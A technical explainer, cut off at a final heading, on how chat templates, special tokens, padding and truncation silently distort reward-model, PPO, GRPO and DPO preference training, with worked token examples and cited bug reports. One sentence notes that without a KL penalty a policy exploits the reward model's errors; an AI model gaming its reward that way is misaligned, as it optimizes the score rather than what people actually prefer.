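# How tokenization, padding and truncation choices change preference-trained models

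## From a preference pair to a batch of tokens

Preference training adjusts a language model to fit judgements, made by people or other AI models, about which of two responses to a prompt is better. Developers either train the language model on these pairs directly or first fit a reward model, which gives a prompt and response a single score, and then train the language model to write responses that score well. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) places this work within post-training, the stages that turn a model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions.

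A language model takes a list of whole numbers as input, each standing for a token, which is a piece of text, often part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary. Before training, a program has to turn every recorded conversation into such a list, cut the lists that are too long, and make their lengths equal so that a processor can handle several at once. The loss for a reward model fits on one line of code, and Lambert says most of the difficulty of implementing one comes from data loading, which includes these steps, and from distributed computing.

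### One pair, step by step

In a preference pair, the prompt might be "Is ice hot?", with "No." as the preferred response and "Yes, very." as the rejected one. A dataset usually stores these as messages, each with a role (user or assistant) and its content. The chat template, a model-specific rule, joins the messages into one string and adds special tokens, which are vocabulary items that mark structure rather than ordinary text. In this example, the template writes a marker for the beginning of the sequence, then the question and the response. Each is preceded by a marker that opens that role's turn and followed by the same closing marker. Other models use other markers. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* shows two chat models that are both built on Mistral-7B but use quite different formats.

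The tokenizer then splits the string into tokens and looks up their numbers. In an invented vocabulary, 1 is the BOS token (beginning of sequence) and 2 is the EOS token (end of sequence), which here closes every turn and so also marks the end of the response. Tokens 3 and 4 open the user's and the assistant's turn. The numbers 11 to 14 stand for "Is", " ice", " hot" and "?", and 21 to 25 for "No", "Yes", ",", " very" and ".". Some of these tokens start with a space because many tokenizers attach a space to the word after it. This is why the plain-text example in Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for one common training program, pairs the prompt "The sky is" with the response " blue.", which starts with a space.

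The preferred conversation has 11 tokens and the rejected one has 13. Truncation cuts any sequence that exceeds a maximum length, so a limit of 13 or more would leave both unchanged. With a limit of 12 and the cut at the end, only the rejected response would lose its EOS token. Real limits are larger. The program in Hugging Face's manual cuts at 1,024 tokens by default.

A batch is a rectangular array, so both rows need the same length. The program fills the shorter row with a padding token, here 0. The padding side is the end where these tokens are added, left or right. This example pads on the right.

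```
Preferred: "No."
tokens           1  3 11 12 13 14  2  4 21 25  2  0  0
attention mask   1  1  1  1  1  1  1  1  1  1  1  0  0
positions        0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10 11 12
loss mask        0  0  0  0  0  0  0  0  1  1  1  0  0

Rejected: "Yes, very."
tokens           1  3 11 12 13 14  2  4 22 23 24 25  2
attention mask   1  1  1  1  1  1  1  1  1  1  1  1  1
positions        0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10 11 12
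loss mask        0  0  0  0  0  0  0  0  1  1  1  1  1
```

The attention mask has a one for each real token and a zero for filler, and the model's attention layers ignore the positions with a zero. The position indices give each token's place in the sequence, which with right padding is a plain count from zero. The loss mask picks out the tokens that count towards the training loss. Here it covers the response and its EOS token and leaves out the prompt, because the aim is to train the model to answer questions and not to predict what users will ask. (A reward model has no use for a loss mask, since it produces one score for the whole row.)

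In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt an early OpenAI project that trained models to summarize Reddit posts, and listed over twenty details that a reimplementation has to settle. Several concern only formatting. Their template ends in "TL;DR:" with no trailing space, each summary begins with a space and ends with an EOS token, and each preference row is 638 tokens long. They capped the post at 512 tokens, and the median preferred summary had 32, so a typical row contained at least 90 or so padding tokens.

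### What the training optimizes

Write x for the prompt, y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one. A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal state at one position, normally the last real token, into a score r(x, y). The margin is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one. Under the standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a judge prefers y⁺ is σ(margin), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of that chance:

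$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^{+}) - r(x, y^{-})\big)$$

The loss depends only on the margin, which is the difference between the two scores. A margin of 0 gives a loss of 0.69, a margin of 2 gives 0.13, and a margin of −2, with the pair in the wrong order, gives 2.13. If a formatting quirk adds half a point to both scores, the loss stays the same, but if it adds half a point only to whichever response has padding after it, the margin changes, and so does what the reward model learns from the pair.

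In reinforcement learning the language model goes by the name of policy, because the method treats it as a rule for choosing the next token. The policy receives the prompt alone, up to and including the marker that opens the assistant's turn (the first eight tokens above), and samples a response, known as a rollout. The reward model scores the rollout. Training then seeks a high average score, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

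$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x, y)\,\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here π is the policy and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The KL divergence, D_KL, is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over the policy's own responses, so it grows when the policy often writes things that the starting model would rarely have written. The constant β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy ends up exploiting the reward model's errors, because the reward model only approximates what people prefer.

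Two algorithms for this objective recur throughout the literature. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses a second network to predict the reward still to come at each token, and from that works out each token's advantage A, meaning how much better or worse things went than predicted. It raises or lowers the token's probability accordingly, but stops once ρ, the ratio of the new probability to the probability at sampling time, has moved further than a small ε from 1 in the favoured direction. For each token it maximizes

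$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced with its DeepSeekMath model, doesn't use the second network. It samples several responses to the same prompt and gives every token in a response the same advantage: the response's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It keeps PPO's clipped ratio and usually adds the drift penalty to the loss as a separate term.

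Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips both the reward model and the sampling. It starts from the same penalized objective, whose best policy has a known formula, and solves that formula for the reward. The reward of a response turns out to be β times the log-ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two responses to one prompt that term drops out, which leaves a loss on the pair itself. With h(y) for the log-ratio, log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x), the loss is

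$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h(y^{+}) - \beta\, h(y^{-})\big)$$

This is the reward model's loss again, with the log-ratios in place of the scores. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its token log-probabilities at positions where the loss mask is 1. That gives three terms for "No." and five for "Yes, very.". Suppose the policy has raised the sum for "No." by 1 relative to the reference model and lowered the sum for "Yes, very." by 3. With β at 0.1, the default in Hugging Face's program, the margin is 0.4 and the loss is 0.51. The same manual warns that DPO typically widens the margin by making the rejected response less likely, rather than by making the preferred one more likely. A falling loss is therefore weak evidence that the model has learnt to write the preferred response.

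### Why formatting errors are silent

Suppose one part of a program renders the example to text, including the BOS marker, and another part then tokenizes that text and adds a second BOS token. Raschka, in *why prompt templates matter*, and Hugging Face both warn about this. The rows now begin 1, 1, 3, 11 and are 14 positions long. Every token ID is still in the vocabulary, the two rows are still the same length, and the masks still fit them, so nothing here should cause an error.

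The training curve also does little to reveal an error in the tokens. At the first step of DPO, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is 0.69, whether the input uses the right template, the wrong template or random tokens. The optimizer then lowers the loss on whatever input it has. An error can even make the loss fall faster. Where rejected responses are longer than preferred ones, truncation removes the EOS token from more of them, and a reward model could then order many pairs correctly by that missing token alone. The finished model still writes fluent text, because a chat model works by continuing a sequence of tokens and can do so fluently even when the sequence is slightly wrong.

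Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* (2023), the post that announced the template feature, called a wrong chat format "a silent error" and warned of severe performance loss, but gave no measurements. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) defines a similar term, "silent bug", as a wrong computation with no crash, hang or error message. In its opening example, a small model trains to zero loss and 100% accuracy. After the model is saved and reloaded, the reported loss is still zero, but accuracy returns to 50%. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) explains that no general detector exists because correct output depends on the context. For example, the row with the doubled BOS token would be correct for a model whose earlier training used two.

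Evaluation catches badly broken post-training setups. According to Lambert, they can lower scores by 10 to 20 points on benchmarks that post-training normally barely changes. Smaller errors are harder to detect. Lambert cites figures from the Olmo 3 project in which repeated runs of the same models had a standard deviation of 0.22 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but 1.24 points on AlpacaEval 3, a test of the chat quality that preference training is supposed to improve. A formatting error that changed the AlpacaEval 3 score by one point would be indistinguishable from noise in a single run.

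The training reward may rise even when prompt templates don't match. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a catalogue of failures in reinforcement learning for language models, describes a run in which training and evaluation render prompts through different templates, and the evaluation score falls as the reward rises. The rate of format errors is zero in training and high in evaluation, so the mismatch is noticeable only if both rates are logged.

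### Different text, different tokens, different numbers

Formatting choices can have three kinds of effect on a model, which differ in their likely size and in how they can be detected.

The model may receive different text because a speaker marker changed or truncation removed part of the text. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on the training of a family of language models, warns that even a missing newline or a trailing space can significantly degrade a model in deployment if that difference was absent during its reinforcement learning. Comparing the two strings character by character reveals all such changes.

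The model may instead receive the same text as different tokens. Willison (2024) shows this with the tokenizer of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. The string that opens the assistant's turn becomes one special token, number 32001, by default, but six ordinary tokens if the user sets the tokenizer to split special tokens. Ordinary words can also be tokenized in more than one way. If " very" became two tokens, say 31 and 32 for " v" and "ery", the rejected response would have six tokens instead of five, and its log-probability would be a sum of six different terms, although the decoded text would look the same. In reinforcement learning, the usual cause is re-encoding, where a program turns the sampled tokens into text and tokenizes that text again. The Laguna team avoided this by passing the token numbers directly from the sampler to the trainer.

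Finally, many training systems sample with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same token from the same weights. Lambert attributes this to differences in low-level routines, numerical precision and how work is divided among processors. As a result, PPO's ratio ρ, which should be exactly 1 before the first update, may start at a different value. The gap is usually negligible for one token but can add up over long responses. If every token's log-probability is off by 0.001 in the same direction, the probability of a 5,000-token response changes by a factor of about 150; if the direction varies at random, most of the discrepancy cancels. Bugs can also cause such differences. *TTrace* (2025), a tool that checks distributed training for errors, detected 11 known silent bugs in two of NVIDIA's training libraries and found 3 new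 ones, which NVIDIA confirmed.

Padding can cause any of these kinds of change, depending on the attention mask and position indices. If both are correct, adding two more padding zeros to the end of the preferred row changes at most the rounding. If the mask has a one where it should have a zero, the padding becomes part of the input, as if the template had written it there. If the position indices are wrong, the tokens stay the same but the model computes different numbers from them, and the difference is not necessarily small.

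## Choosing the chat template and special tokens

Most preference training starts from a model that has already been trained on chats in a particular template. The publisher usually stores this template with the tokenizer, and a developer has good reason to keep it because the model has learnt to use its markers. A base model has only learnt to continue text, without a template, so the developer has to pick one. Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* documents a function that copies the template from another model and sets the EOS token to match. If the copied template uses special tokens that the base model's vocabulary lacks, the model also needs new entries in its table of token vectors. These entries have no learnt meaning until training adjusts them.

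Software can also change the template without the developer asking it to. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the company's training library recognizes common model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen3, and replaces their templates with patched versions that fix problems in training. The template on a model's download page may therefore differ from the one that formatted the training data.

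### How one BOS token becomes two

A chat template outputs text, so it writes each special token as a string, which the tokenizer later converts to a single token ID. Many tokenizers also have a setting that adds a BOS token to the start of any text they process, even if the text already begins with one. The number of BOS tokens therefore depends on both the template and this tokenizer setting, which are usually defined in different places.

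| | Tokenizer adds a BOS token | Tokenizer adds none |
|---|---|---|
| Template writes a BOS token | two | one |
| Template writes none | one | none |

In *Missing BOS token in tokenized text*, ZhaofengWu tokenized the one-word message "test" with the tokenizer of a Llama 3 model that the group RLHFlow had fine-tuned, and got the seven numbers in the first row below. Tokens 128006 and 128007 enclose the role name, "user" (882). Token 198 is a line break, 1985 is "test" and 128009 ends the turn. The second row adds Llama 3's BOS token, 128000, once, and the third adds it twice.

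```
no BOS     128006 882 128007 198 1985 128009 198
one BOS    128000 128006 882 128007 198 1985 128009 198
two BOS    128000 128000 128006 882 128007 198 1985 128009 198
```

irvingjr, in *duplicated bos_token when using apply_chat_template with Tokenizer*, reported the doubling for another model. Its template wrote a BOS token before the first message, and its tokenizer was set to add one as well. irvingjr noted that Hugging Face's program for supervised fine-tuning, the stage that usually precedes preference training, tokenized text with the same setting.

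To avoid a doubled BOS token, Hugging Face recommends letting the template function tokenize the text or, if the text is rendered first, turning off the tokenizer's own special tokens. Both methods assume that the template adds the BOS token. Skywork removed it from the templates of two well-known reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, to prevent the same doubling, and warned users not to rely on the template for it. Following Hugging Face's advice with these two models therefore produces no BOS token at all. For the later Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, Skywork's example code instead deletes any BOS token from the start of the rendered text before the tokenizer adds its own.

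The fault also occurs in programs that run finished models, such as llama.cpp. The code change *common : fix double bos, use common_chat_templates for add_bos and add_eos* addresses a case where llama.cpp's settings for adding BOS and EOS tokens could differ from the template's. When they differed, the step that removes duplicate tokens did not run.

Doubled tokens are easy to overlook, even in a printout. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, about a tool for scoring reward models, shows five rows of token IDs from a reward model based on Mistral-7B. Two of the rows begin 1, 1, 733, where 1 is the BOS token. The author notes the missing EOS tokens at the end of those rows but doesn't mention the extra BOS tokens at the start.

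The extra BOS token comes before both responses in a preference pair, so any change it makes equally to both scores cancels in the margin. This is a reason to expect little damage to training, as long as every row has the same number of BOS tokens.

### Missing and doubled end markers

The end marker comes after the response, so it is part of what the model learns to write. In the earlier example, the row for "No." could end in three ways:

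```
correct    1 3 11 12 13 14 2 4 21 25 2
missing    1 3 11 12 13 14 2 4 21 25
doubled    1 3 11 12 13 14 2 4 21 25 2 2
```

In DPO, the row without an end marker contributes two log-probabilities instead of three, and the policy learns nothing from it about when to stop. The row with two end markers contributes four, and the last is the log-probability of a second EOS token after the first. If training raises that last term by 2 after both the preferred and the rejected response, then with β at 0.1 each side of the comparison increases by 0.2 and the increases cancel.

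Supervised fine-tuning has no rejected response to cancel out a duplicate EOS, so the model learns to write EOS twice. This is harmless if sampling stops at the first one. For reward models, Interconnects found that forcing the tokenizer to add an EOS token sometimes produced two, and offered the opinion, not a measurement, that this "shouldn't be a big deal, but could cause small problems".

Some templates have two end markers, one for the turn and one for the whole sequence, and sampling code has to be set up to recognize which one ends a response. The original Phi-3-mini template includes both. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) kept the end-of-turn marker but removed the EOS token "due to incompatibility", which they do not explain further. They used the shortened template for reward model training, PPO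 and evaluation sampling, so the change cannot account for differences between the training methods they compared. It may have affected all their Phi-3 scores, including the model's 18.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0 before their training, but they report no run with the original template.

An end-of-sequence (EOS) token can also appear in the middle of a sequence. *test dpo trainer*, a test file for Hugging Face's DPO program, covers an option that adds special tokens to the prompt. With this option, the prompt "The sky is" becomes 0, 464, 6766, 318, 2 and the response " blue" becomes 4171, 2, where 0 is BOS and 2 is EOS. The joined sequence therefore has an EOS token between prompt and response. This suits a model that learnt the format in earlier training, but to a model trained with EOS only at the end of documents, the response would appear to belong to a new document.

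### The space between prompt and response

In that test, 4171 stands for " blue" with its leading space. The tokenizer encodes "blue" without the space differently. With S for a space on its own and B for "blue" without a space, there are three ways to join the prompt and the response:

```
space on the response    464 6766 318   | 4171    "The sky is"  + " blue"
space on the prompt      464 6766 318 S | B       "The sky is " + "blue"
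space missing            464 6766 318   | B       "The sky is"  + "blue"
```

The last version reads "The sky isblue", an error that is visible when the text is printed. The middle version looks right in print, but the tokenizer normally keeps the space with the word. The model has therefore rarely been trained on a separate space followed by "blue" and may predict badly at that point. Prompts in use end without a space, so if training prompts end with one, DPO compares the responses in a context that will not occur in use.

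Guidance's *The Art of Prompt Design* demonstrates the effect with a web link. When the prompt ended in "http:", the model added a space before the two slashes, which broke the link. When the prompt ended in "http", the model wrote a valid link. The first prompt probably failed because the vocabulary has a single token for "://", so slashes almost never followed a separate colon in the training text. *Practical consequences of tokenization details* quotes a writer whose open models played chess "much, much worse" when the list of moves in the prompt ended with a space. Both are anecdotes about prompting, not preference training, but every preference pair also has a boundary between prompt and response.

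A dataset can create the fault if it does not mark where the prompt ends. Hugging Face's DPO program accepts pairs without a separate prompt, such as "The sky is blue." and "The sky is green.", although the manual recommends an explicit one. Both sentences begin with "The sky is ", including the trailing space, so a program that split them exactly where they diverge would leave the space on the prompt.

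Chat templates that put a special token at the boundary mostly avoid this problem, because the tokenizer splits the text at special tokens before it processes the words. Templates that mark the boundary with plain text, like the "TL;DR:" used by Huang and colleagues, are more prone to it.

The order of joining and tokenizing also matters. Axolotl, a program for fine-tuning models, tokenizes the pieces of a prompt separately and then joins the lists of token numbers, whereas Hugging Face's templates join the text first. In *Tokenization Gotchas*, the same prompt begins with 1, 518, 25580, 29962 when tokenized Axolotl's way and 1, 29961, 25580, 29962 when tokenized Hugging Face's way. Tokens 518 and 29961 both stand for an opening square bracket, but 518 includes a space before it. A developer who trained with one program and served the model with the other would change a token in every prompt,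 even with the same template.

### Different templates in training and in use

The right template for a model reproduces the tokens used in its training, including any mistakes. RLHFlow explained in a reply to ZhaofengWu that Llama 3's tokenizer had received two bug fixes after the project, and that RLHFlow had adopted only one of them. It had therefore trained its model without a BOS token, and it also deleted the token when running its reward model. A user who changed the template to match the official Llama 3 model would have introduced a mismatch with RLHFlow's training.

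RLHFlow put the effect on the reward model's accuracy at less than 1%, but did not name a test set. A difference that small would be hard to detect because, according to Interconnects, an error of 1 to 3% is unavoidable in most accuracy results for reward models. Accuracy can also hide a larger change in the scores. In Interconnects' tests, an incorrect template changed one reward model's agreement with the preference labels by only a point or two but lowered its average score by almost a full point. A uniform shift would not affect GRPO, but a developer who keeps only the responses above a fixed score would get different data.

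Hugging Face's template function adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn only on request, so the prompt may lack it when the policy samples. Hugging Face warns that without this marker, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. In reinforcement learning, the reward model would then score some rollouts as answers when they are actually further questions.

The evidence on how much such mismatches change refusals or helpfulness is weaker. Hugging Face, Skywork and llama.cpp's developers describe faults and remedies but give no scores from before and after. Their accounts establish that the faults occur in widely used software, but not how much harm they do. A changed response also does not prove that a model has become worse. If a program always picks the most likely token, a slight change in the probabilities can change which of two close candidates it picks.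 Every later token may then differ, although the new response could be just as good.

### How much a reward model attends to special tokens

Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Context*, examined which parts of its input a reward model attends to. They built a reward model from Llama 3.1 8B and trained it on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of about 161,000 training pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness. Each input consisted of a BOS token, the prompt with any earlier conversation, an EOS token, the response and a final EOS token. The model computed its score from the final EOS token.

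In each layer, attention gives the tokens weights that sum to 1 and mixes information from them in those proportions. On validation data, the BOS token and the EOS token after the prompt together received 60 to 89% of the weight, depending on the layer, while the prompt received 5 to 22% and the response 6 to 20%. Dou and colleagues conclude that the model relies too little on the prompt.

The attention weights alone are poor evidence for that conclusion. In six of the seven groups of layers, the prompt as a whole received at least as much weight as the response. In this type of model, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the BOS token at the start holds no information about the prompt or the response and contributes the same thing to every score. The EOS token after the prompt can hold a summary of everything before it, so some of the attention to it may be indirect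 attention to the prompt. Dou and colleagues also report that the model attends more to the prompt when it judges a pair correctly, but their figures are shares of the attention within the prompt. These shares add up to 1 for both correct and incorrect judgements, so they cannot show a difference in total attention to the prompt.

The researchers tested the model's reliance on the prompt more directly by removing a growing share of each prompt from its beginning and measuring how often the model still scored the preferred response higher. Accuracy was 72.0% with the full prompt, 71.88% with half of it removed, 68.48% with 90% removed and 61.84% with 97% removed, compared with 50% for guessing. The model could therefore rank many pairs correctly from the response and the last few words of the prompt. The dataset may partly explain this, because Dou and colleagues found that the information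 relevant to judging a response tends to come late in the prompt. The last 10% of a 300-token conversation is 30 tokens, which is enough for a short question.

Their strongest evidence comes from cases where the prompt decides which response is better. On a dataset where changing the scenario reverses the correct preference, the reward model kept its original choice for 81% of samples. In one example, the researchers replaced a request for tips on switching to a plant-based diet with a request for ways to reduce environmental impact, but kept the original answer about meal preparation and balanced nutrition. The score fell only from 3.06 to 2.91. When they added terms to the training loss that encourage attention to the relevant parts of the prompt, average accuracy on four test sets from outside the training data rose from 58.80% to 60.74%.

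Dou and colleagues did not add or remove special tokens, so their results do not measure the effect of a doubled BOS token, but a rough calculation shows why it could matter. Suppose the BOS token has an attention weight of 0.44, as it did in some of the middle layers, and a second one attracts attention just as strongly. Because the weights must sum to 1, each original weight is divided by 1.44, and every token in the prompt and response loses 31% of its weight. Later layers may compensate, and a model may give the second BOS token much less attention than the first. RLHFlow's figure of less than 1% is for a missing BOS token, not a doubled one, but it suggests that a reward model's accuracy can survive a change at the position that draws the most attention.

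## Cutting long preference pairs to length

Longer rows need more memory, so most training programs set a maximum length. *reducing memory*, a guide for users of Hugging Face's training library TRL, explains that a limit that is too high can exhaust the memory, while one that is too low discards tokens at the end of a sequence that may matter. Depending on its settings, a program can handle a row over the limit by keeping only the start or the end, giving the prompt and the response separate limits, removing whole paragraphs from the prompt, or dropping the pair.

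The table shows the results of applying four of these methods to three invented pairs at a limit of 1,024 tokens. Each cell gives the number of tokens kept as prompt + response, first for the preferred sequence and then for the rejected one. Each full response ends with an EOS token, and an asterisk marks a shortened response that has lost it.

| | Prompt 1,024, responses 300 and 100 | Prompt 900, responses 300 and 100 | Prompt 950, responses 300 and 200 |
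|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the start | 1,024 + 0; 1,024 + 0 | 900 + 124*; 900 + 100 | 950 + 74*; 950 + 74* |
| Keep the end | 724 + 300; 924 + 100 | 724 + 300; 900 + 100 | 724 + 300; 824 + 200 |
| Separate limits of 512 | 512 + 300; 512 + 100 | 512 + 300; 512 + 100 | 512 + 300; 512 + 200 |
| Drop the pair | nothing | nothing | nothing |

### When the prompt fills the limit

If the program keeps the start of the row, a prompt of 1,024 tokens leaves no room for either response. The two rows become identical and the loss mask is zero everywhere, so each response's log-probability is an empty sum, which equals 0. The DPO margin is therefore 0 as well:

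$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(0) = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$$

The loss has this value whatever the model's weights are, so its gradient is zero and the policy learns nothing from the pair. A reward model also learns nothing, because it gives identical rows the same score.

Such pairs waste computation and distort the training logs. If two of the eight pairs in a batch are empty, only six contribute to the gradient, but their sum is still divided by eight. If 10% of a dataset's pairs are empty, the average loss cannot fall below 0.069 and the logged accuracy cannot exceed 90%. The accuracy is limited because Hugging Face's DPO program counts a pair as correct only when the preferred response has the higher implicit reward, and the two rewards in an empty pair are equal. A developer could easily mistake either limit for the effect of noise in the preference labels.

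Cutting long pairs usually raises no error, but models that read images are an exception. Hugging Face warns that truncation can remove image tokens from their input and cause errors during training. It advises developers to remove the length limit for these models unless they have checked that no image tokens will be lost.

### When only one response keeps its ending

Truncating the pair with a 900-token prompt removes less text but may do more harm. Its preferred row has 1,200 tokens, so keeping the start cuts the last 176, including the EOS token. The rejected row has 1,000 tokens and stays whole, so only the rejected response still ends with an EOS token.

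In the full pair, DPO raises the log-probability of the EOS token after the preferred response and lowers it after the rejected one. With β at 0.1, both pushes have a weight of 0.05 at the first training step. After the cut, only the downward push remains. Suppose the policy initially gives the rejected response's EOS token a probability of 90% (a log-probability of about −0.1), and training lowers the log-probability to −5. This change alone adds 0.49 to the margin and reduces the loss from 0.69 to 0.48, although the policy has learnt nothing about which answer is better. A policy that generalized from many such pairs would tend to keep writing after its answer was complete.

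When the rejected response is longer, the effect is reversed, and having an ending becomes a sign of the preferred response. The net effect on a dataset depends on whether the preferred or the rejected response tends to be longer in pairs that exceed the limit. Averages over the whole dataset may be a poor guide to this. In the summarization data that Huang and colleagues used, the median preferred response is only two tokens longer than the median rejected one, but the longest responses reach 169 tokens.

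A reward model can use the same cue, in this case by giving lower scores to rows that end with an EOS token. This changes little among complete responses, since they all end with EOS, but it could favour responses that hit a length limit during reinforcement learning.

Some training libraries put an EOS token back after the cut. OpenRLHF replaces the last token of a shortened sequence with EOS, according to a TRL maintainer in albertvillanova's GitHub discussion *Remove truncation_mode from DPO* (2026). In the example, the preferred response would then be 123 ordinary tokens followed by EOS, and would probably end mid-sentence. DPO would raise the probability of stopping there and lower the probability of stopping after the complete rejected answer.

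The forced EOS token also gets an unusually large gradient. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its raw score, the model's output before conversion to probabilities, is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. For a word to which the policy already assigns a probability of 0.95, this is 0.05. For an EOS token in mid-sentence, with a probability of perhaps 0.001, it is 0.999, about 20 times as large. If both responses are cut, as in the pair with a 950-token prompt, both get a forced EOS after 73 tokens. The two effects then cancel only partly, because different text precedes each EOS.

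Forcing EOS makes more sense for a reward model. Every row then ends with the same token, so the model can't use a missing EOS to tell which response was longer. But the model also trains on truncated text marked as a finished answer, and sometimes as the preferred one. The maintainers' discussion includes no measurements of either effect.

### When the two responses follow different prompts

Keeping the end of each row protects the responses and their EOS tokens, but it shortens the prompt by a different amount in each row. With a 950-token prompt, the preferred row is 226 tokens over the limit and the rejected row is 126 over, so the preferred response follows the last 724 tokens of the prompt and the rejected response follows the last 824.

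Losing 100 more tokens can matter a great deal if they contain instructions. Suppose the prompt opens with a 150-token system message containing the developer's standing instructions, and the judge preferred the response that followed them. Truncation removes the whole message from the preferred row but leaves its last 24 tokens in the rejected row. The policy then learns to give the preferred response without seeing the instructions, and to avoid the rejected response after seeing a fragment of them.

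It also undermines the derivation of DPO, in which the prompt-only part of the reward, β log Z(x), cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. If the preferred response follows x₁ and the rejected one follows x₂, the difference in reward is

$$\beta\,h(y^{+}) - \beta\,h(y^{-}) + \beta\big(\log Z(x_1) - \log Z(x_2)\big)$$

The program computes only the first two terms. The omitted difference is hard to compute and varies from pair to pair, so the loss no longer exactly matches the judge's comparison.

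The damage may be small for ordinary conversations. Dou and colleagues' reward model stayed almost as accurate when they removed half of each prompt before it scored the responses, but they did not train a model on pairs with mismatched prompts.

An earlier version of TRL, 0.16.0, had a worse problem because it padded rows before cutting them. In *keep_end can cause NaNs in output logs*, jdebaer traced invalid values in the training log to this order. Suppose the longest row in a batch has 1,500 tokens and another has 150. Padding on the right adds 1,350 padding tokens to the short row, so keeping the last 1,024 positions leaves only padding. The average of the model's outputs over the response is then undefined, which is the invalid value jdebaer noticed. The response's log-probability becomes 0 and goes into the loss without an error. If the reference model receives the same empty row,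 its log-probability is also 0, and the pair trains the policy on the other response alone. Hugging Face's current manual requires developers who write their own batching code to cut sequences before padding them.

### Cutting the prompt separately

A program can avoid mismatched prompts by shortening the prompt once, before attaching the responses. TRL used to offer this through separate limits for the prompt and the response. In *test dpo trainer*, a four-token limit removes the BOS token (0) from the start of the prompt 0, 464, 6766, 318, 2, and a one-token limit removes the EOS token (2) from the end of the response 4171, 2.

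With separate limits of 512 tokens for the prompt and each response, all three pairs in the table keep both responses whole and give them the same prompt. However, the pair with a 900-token prompt loses 388 prompt tokens, even though its longer row then fills only 812 of the 1,024 positions. If one response exceeds 512 tokens and the other doesn't, the longer one still loses its EOS token. Hugging Face's DPO settings no longer include these separate limits.

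Huang and colleagues shortened prompts by removing whole paragraphs. Their reproduction of OpenAI's summarization project, one of the better documented tests of preference training, used Pythia, a family of openly available language models, at sizes of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. At each size they trained the model on 116,722 posts with summaries written by people, then trained a reward model on 92,858 preference pairs, then trained the policy with PPO. They used the same learning rate throughout and repeated the training with four random seeds to show how much results varied by chance. They used GPT-3.5 to judge how often the finished models' summaries were better than the human ones. The two larger models outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released.

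If the formatted post exceeded 512 tokens, their program found the last line break in the post and removed the text after it. It kept the closing "TL;DR:", so the model still received the cue to begin a summary. In their example, a 519-token post was cut to 449 tokens. This removed 70 tokens when the post was only seven over the limit, but it let the text stop at the end of a paragraph.

This method has its own risk, because the end of a post often contains the outcome of the story. The paragraph removed in the example describes what happened after an awkward declaration of love. If the judges had read the whole post, they might well have preferred a summary that mentioned the outcome. After the cut, that summary would describe events missing from the prompt, and training on the pair would reward the model for inventing them. Huang and colleagues did not compare paragraph removal with other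 methods, so their results don't show whether it helped.

Dropping the pair avoids all these distortions but changes the mix of training data. Pairs with long documents, long conversations or programming tasks are the most likely to be dropped. If the longer response usually wins in the pairs over the limit, a model trained without them may have a weaker preference for long answers.

### An early comparison of truncation sides

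Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, compared truncation sides in an appendix to a study of personalized preferences. They trained reward models from LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, on Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, with a limit of 512 tokens. Their standard method cut the start of the row in order to keep as much of the response as possible. They tested three of the four combinations of padding side and truncation side:

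| Padding | Part removed | Helpful and Harmless test sets | WebGPT and GPT-4-LLM test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | start | best | best |
| left | start | similar to the best | clearly worse |
| right | end | worst | below the best; slightly ahead of left padding on GPT-4-LLM |

The first and last rows differ only in the truncation side, and cutting the start was better on every test set. This fits a later finding by Dou and colleagues that, in the same training data, the information needed to judge a response tends to come late in the prompt. Cutting the end also removes text from the response that the model has to judge.

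Left padding did clearly worse than right padding on the two datasets not used in training. This result is harder to explain, because the padding side should hardly affect a reward model when the attention mask and position indices are correct. Cheng and colleagues suggest that right padding matches LLaMA's original training better, but the gap could also come from incorrect masks or position indices, or from chance.

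The comparison appears as plotted curves, with no table of accuracies and no mention of repeated runs. The WebGPT test set contains at most 980 pairs, so at the standard model's 64% accuracy, the standard error from the choice of test pairs alone is about 1.5 percentage points. The experiment is also old. It used LLaMA-7B, which dates from early 2023, and a limit of 512 tokens, half of TRL's current default. It supports keeping the end of the text for reward models trained on short conversations, but is weak evidence about DPO, long documents or prompts that begin with important instructions.

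### How much of the response the preference depends on

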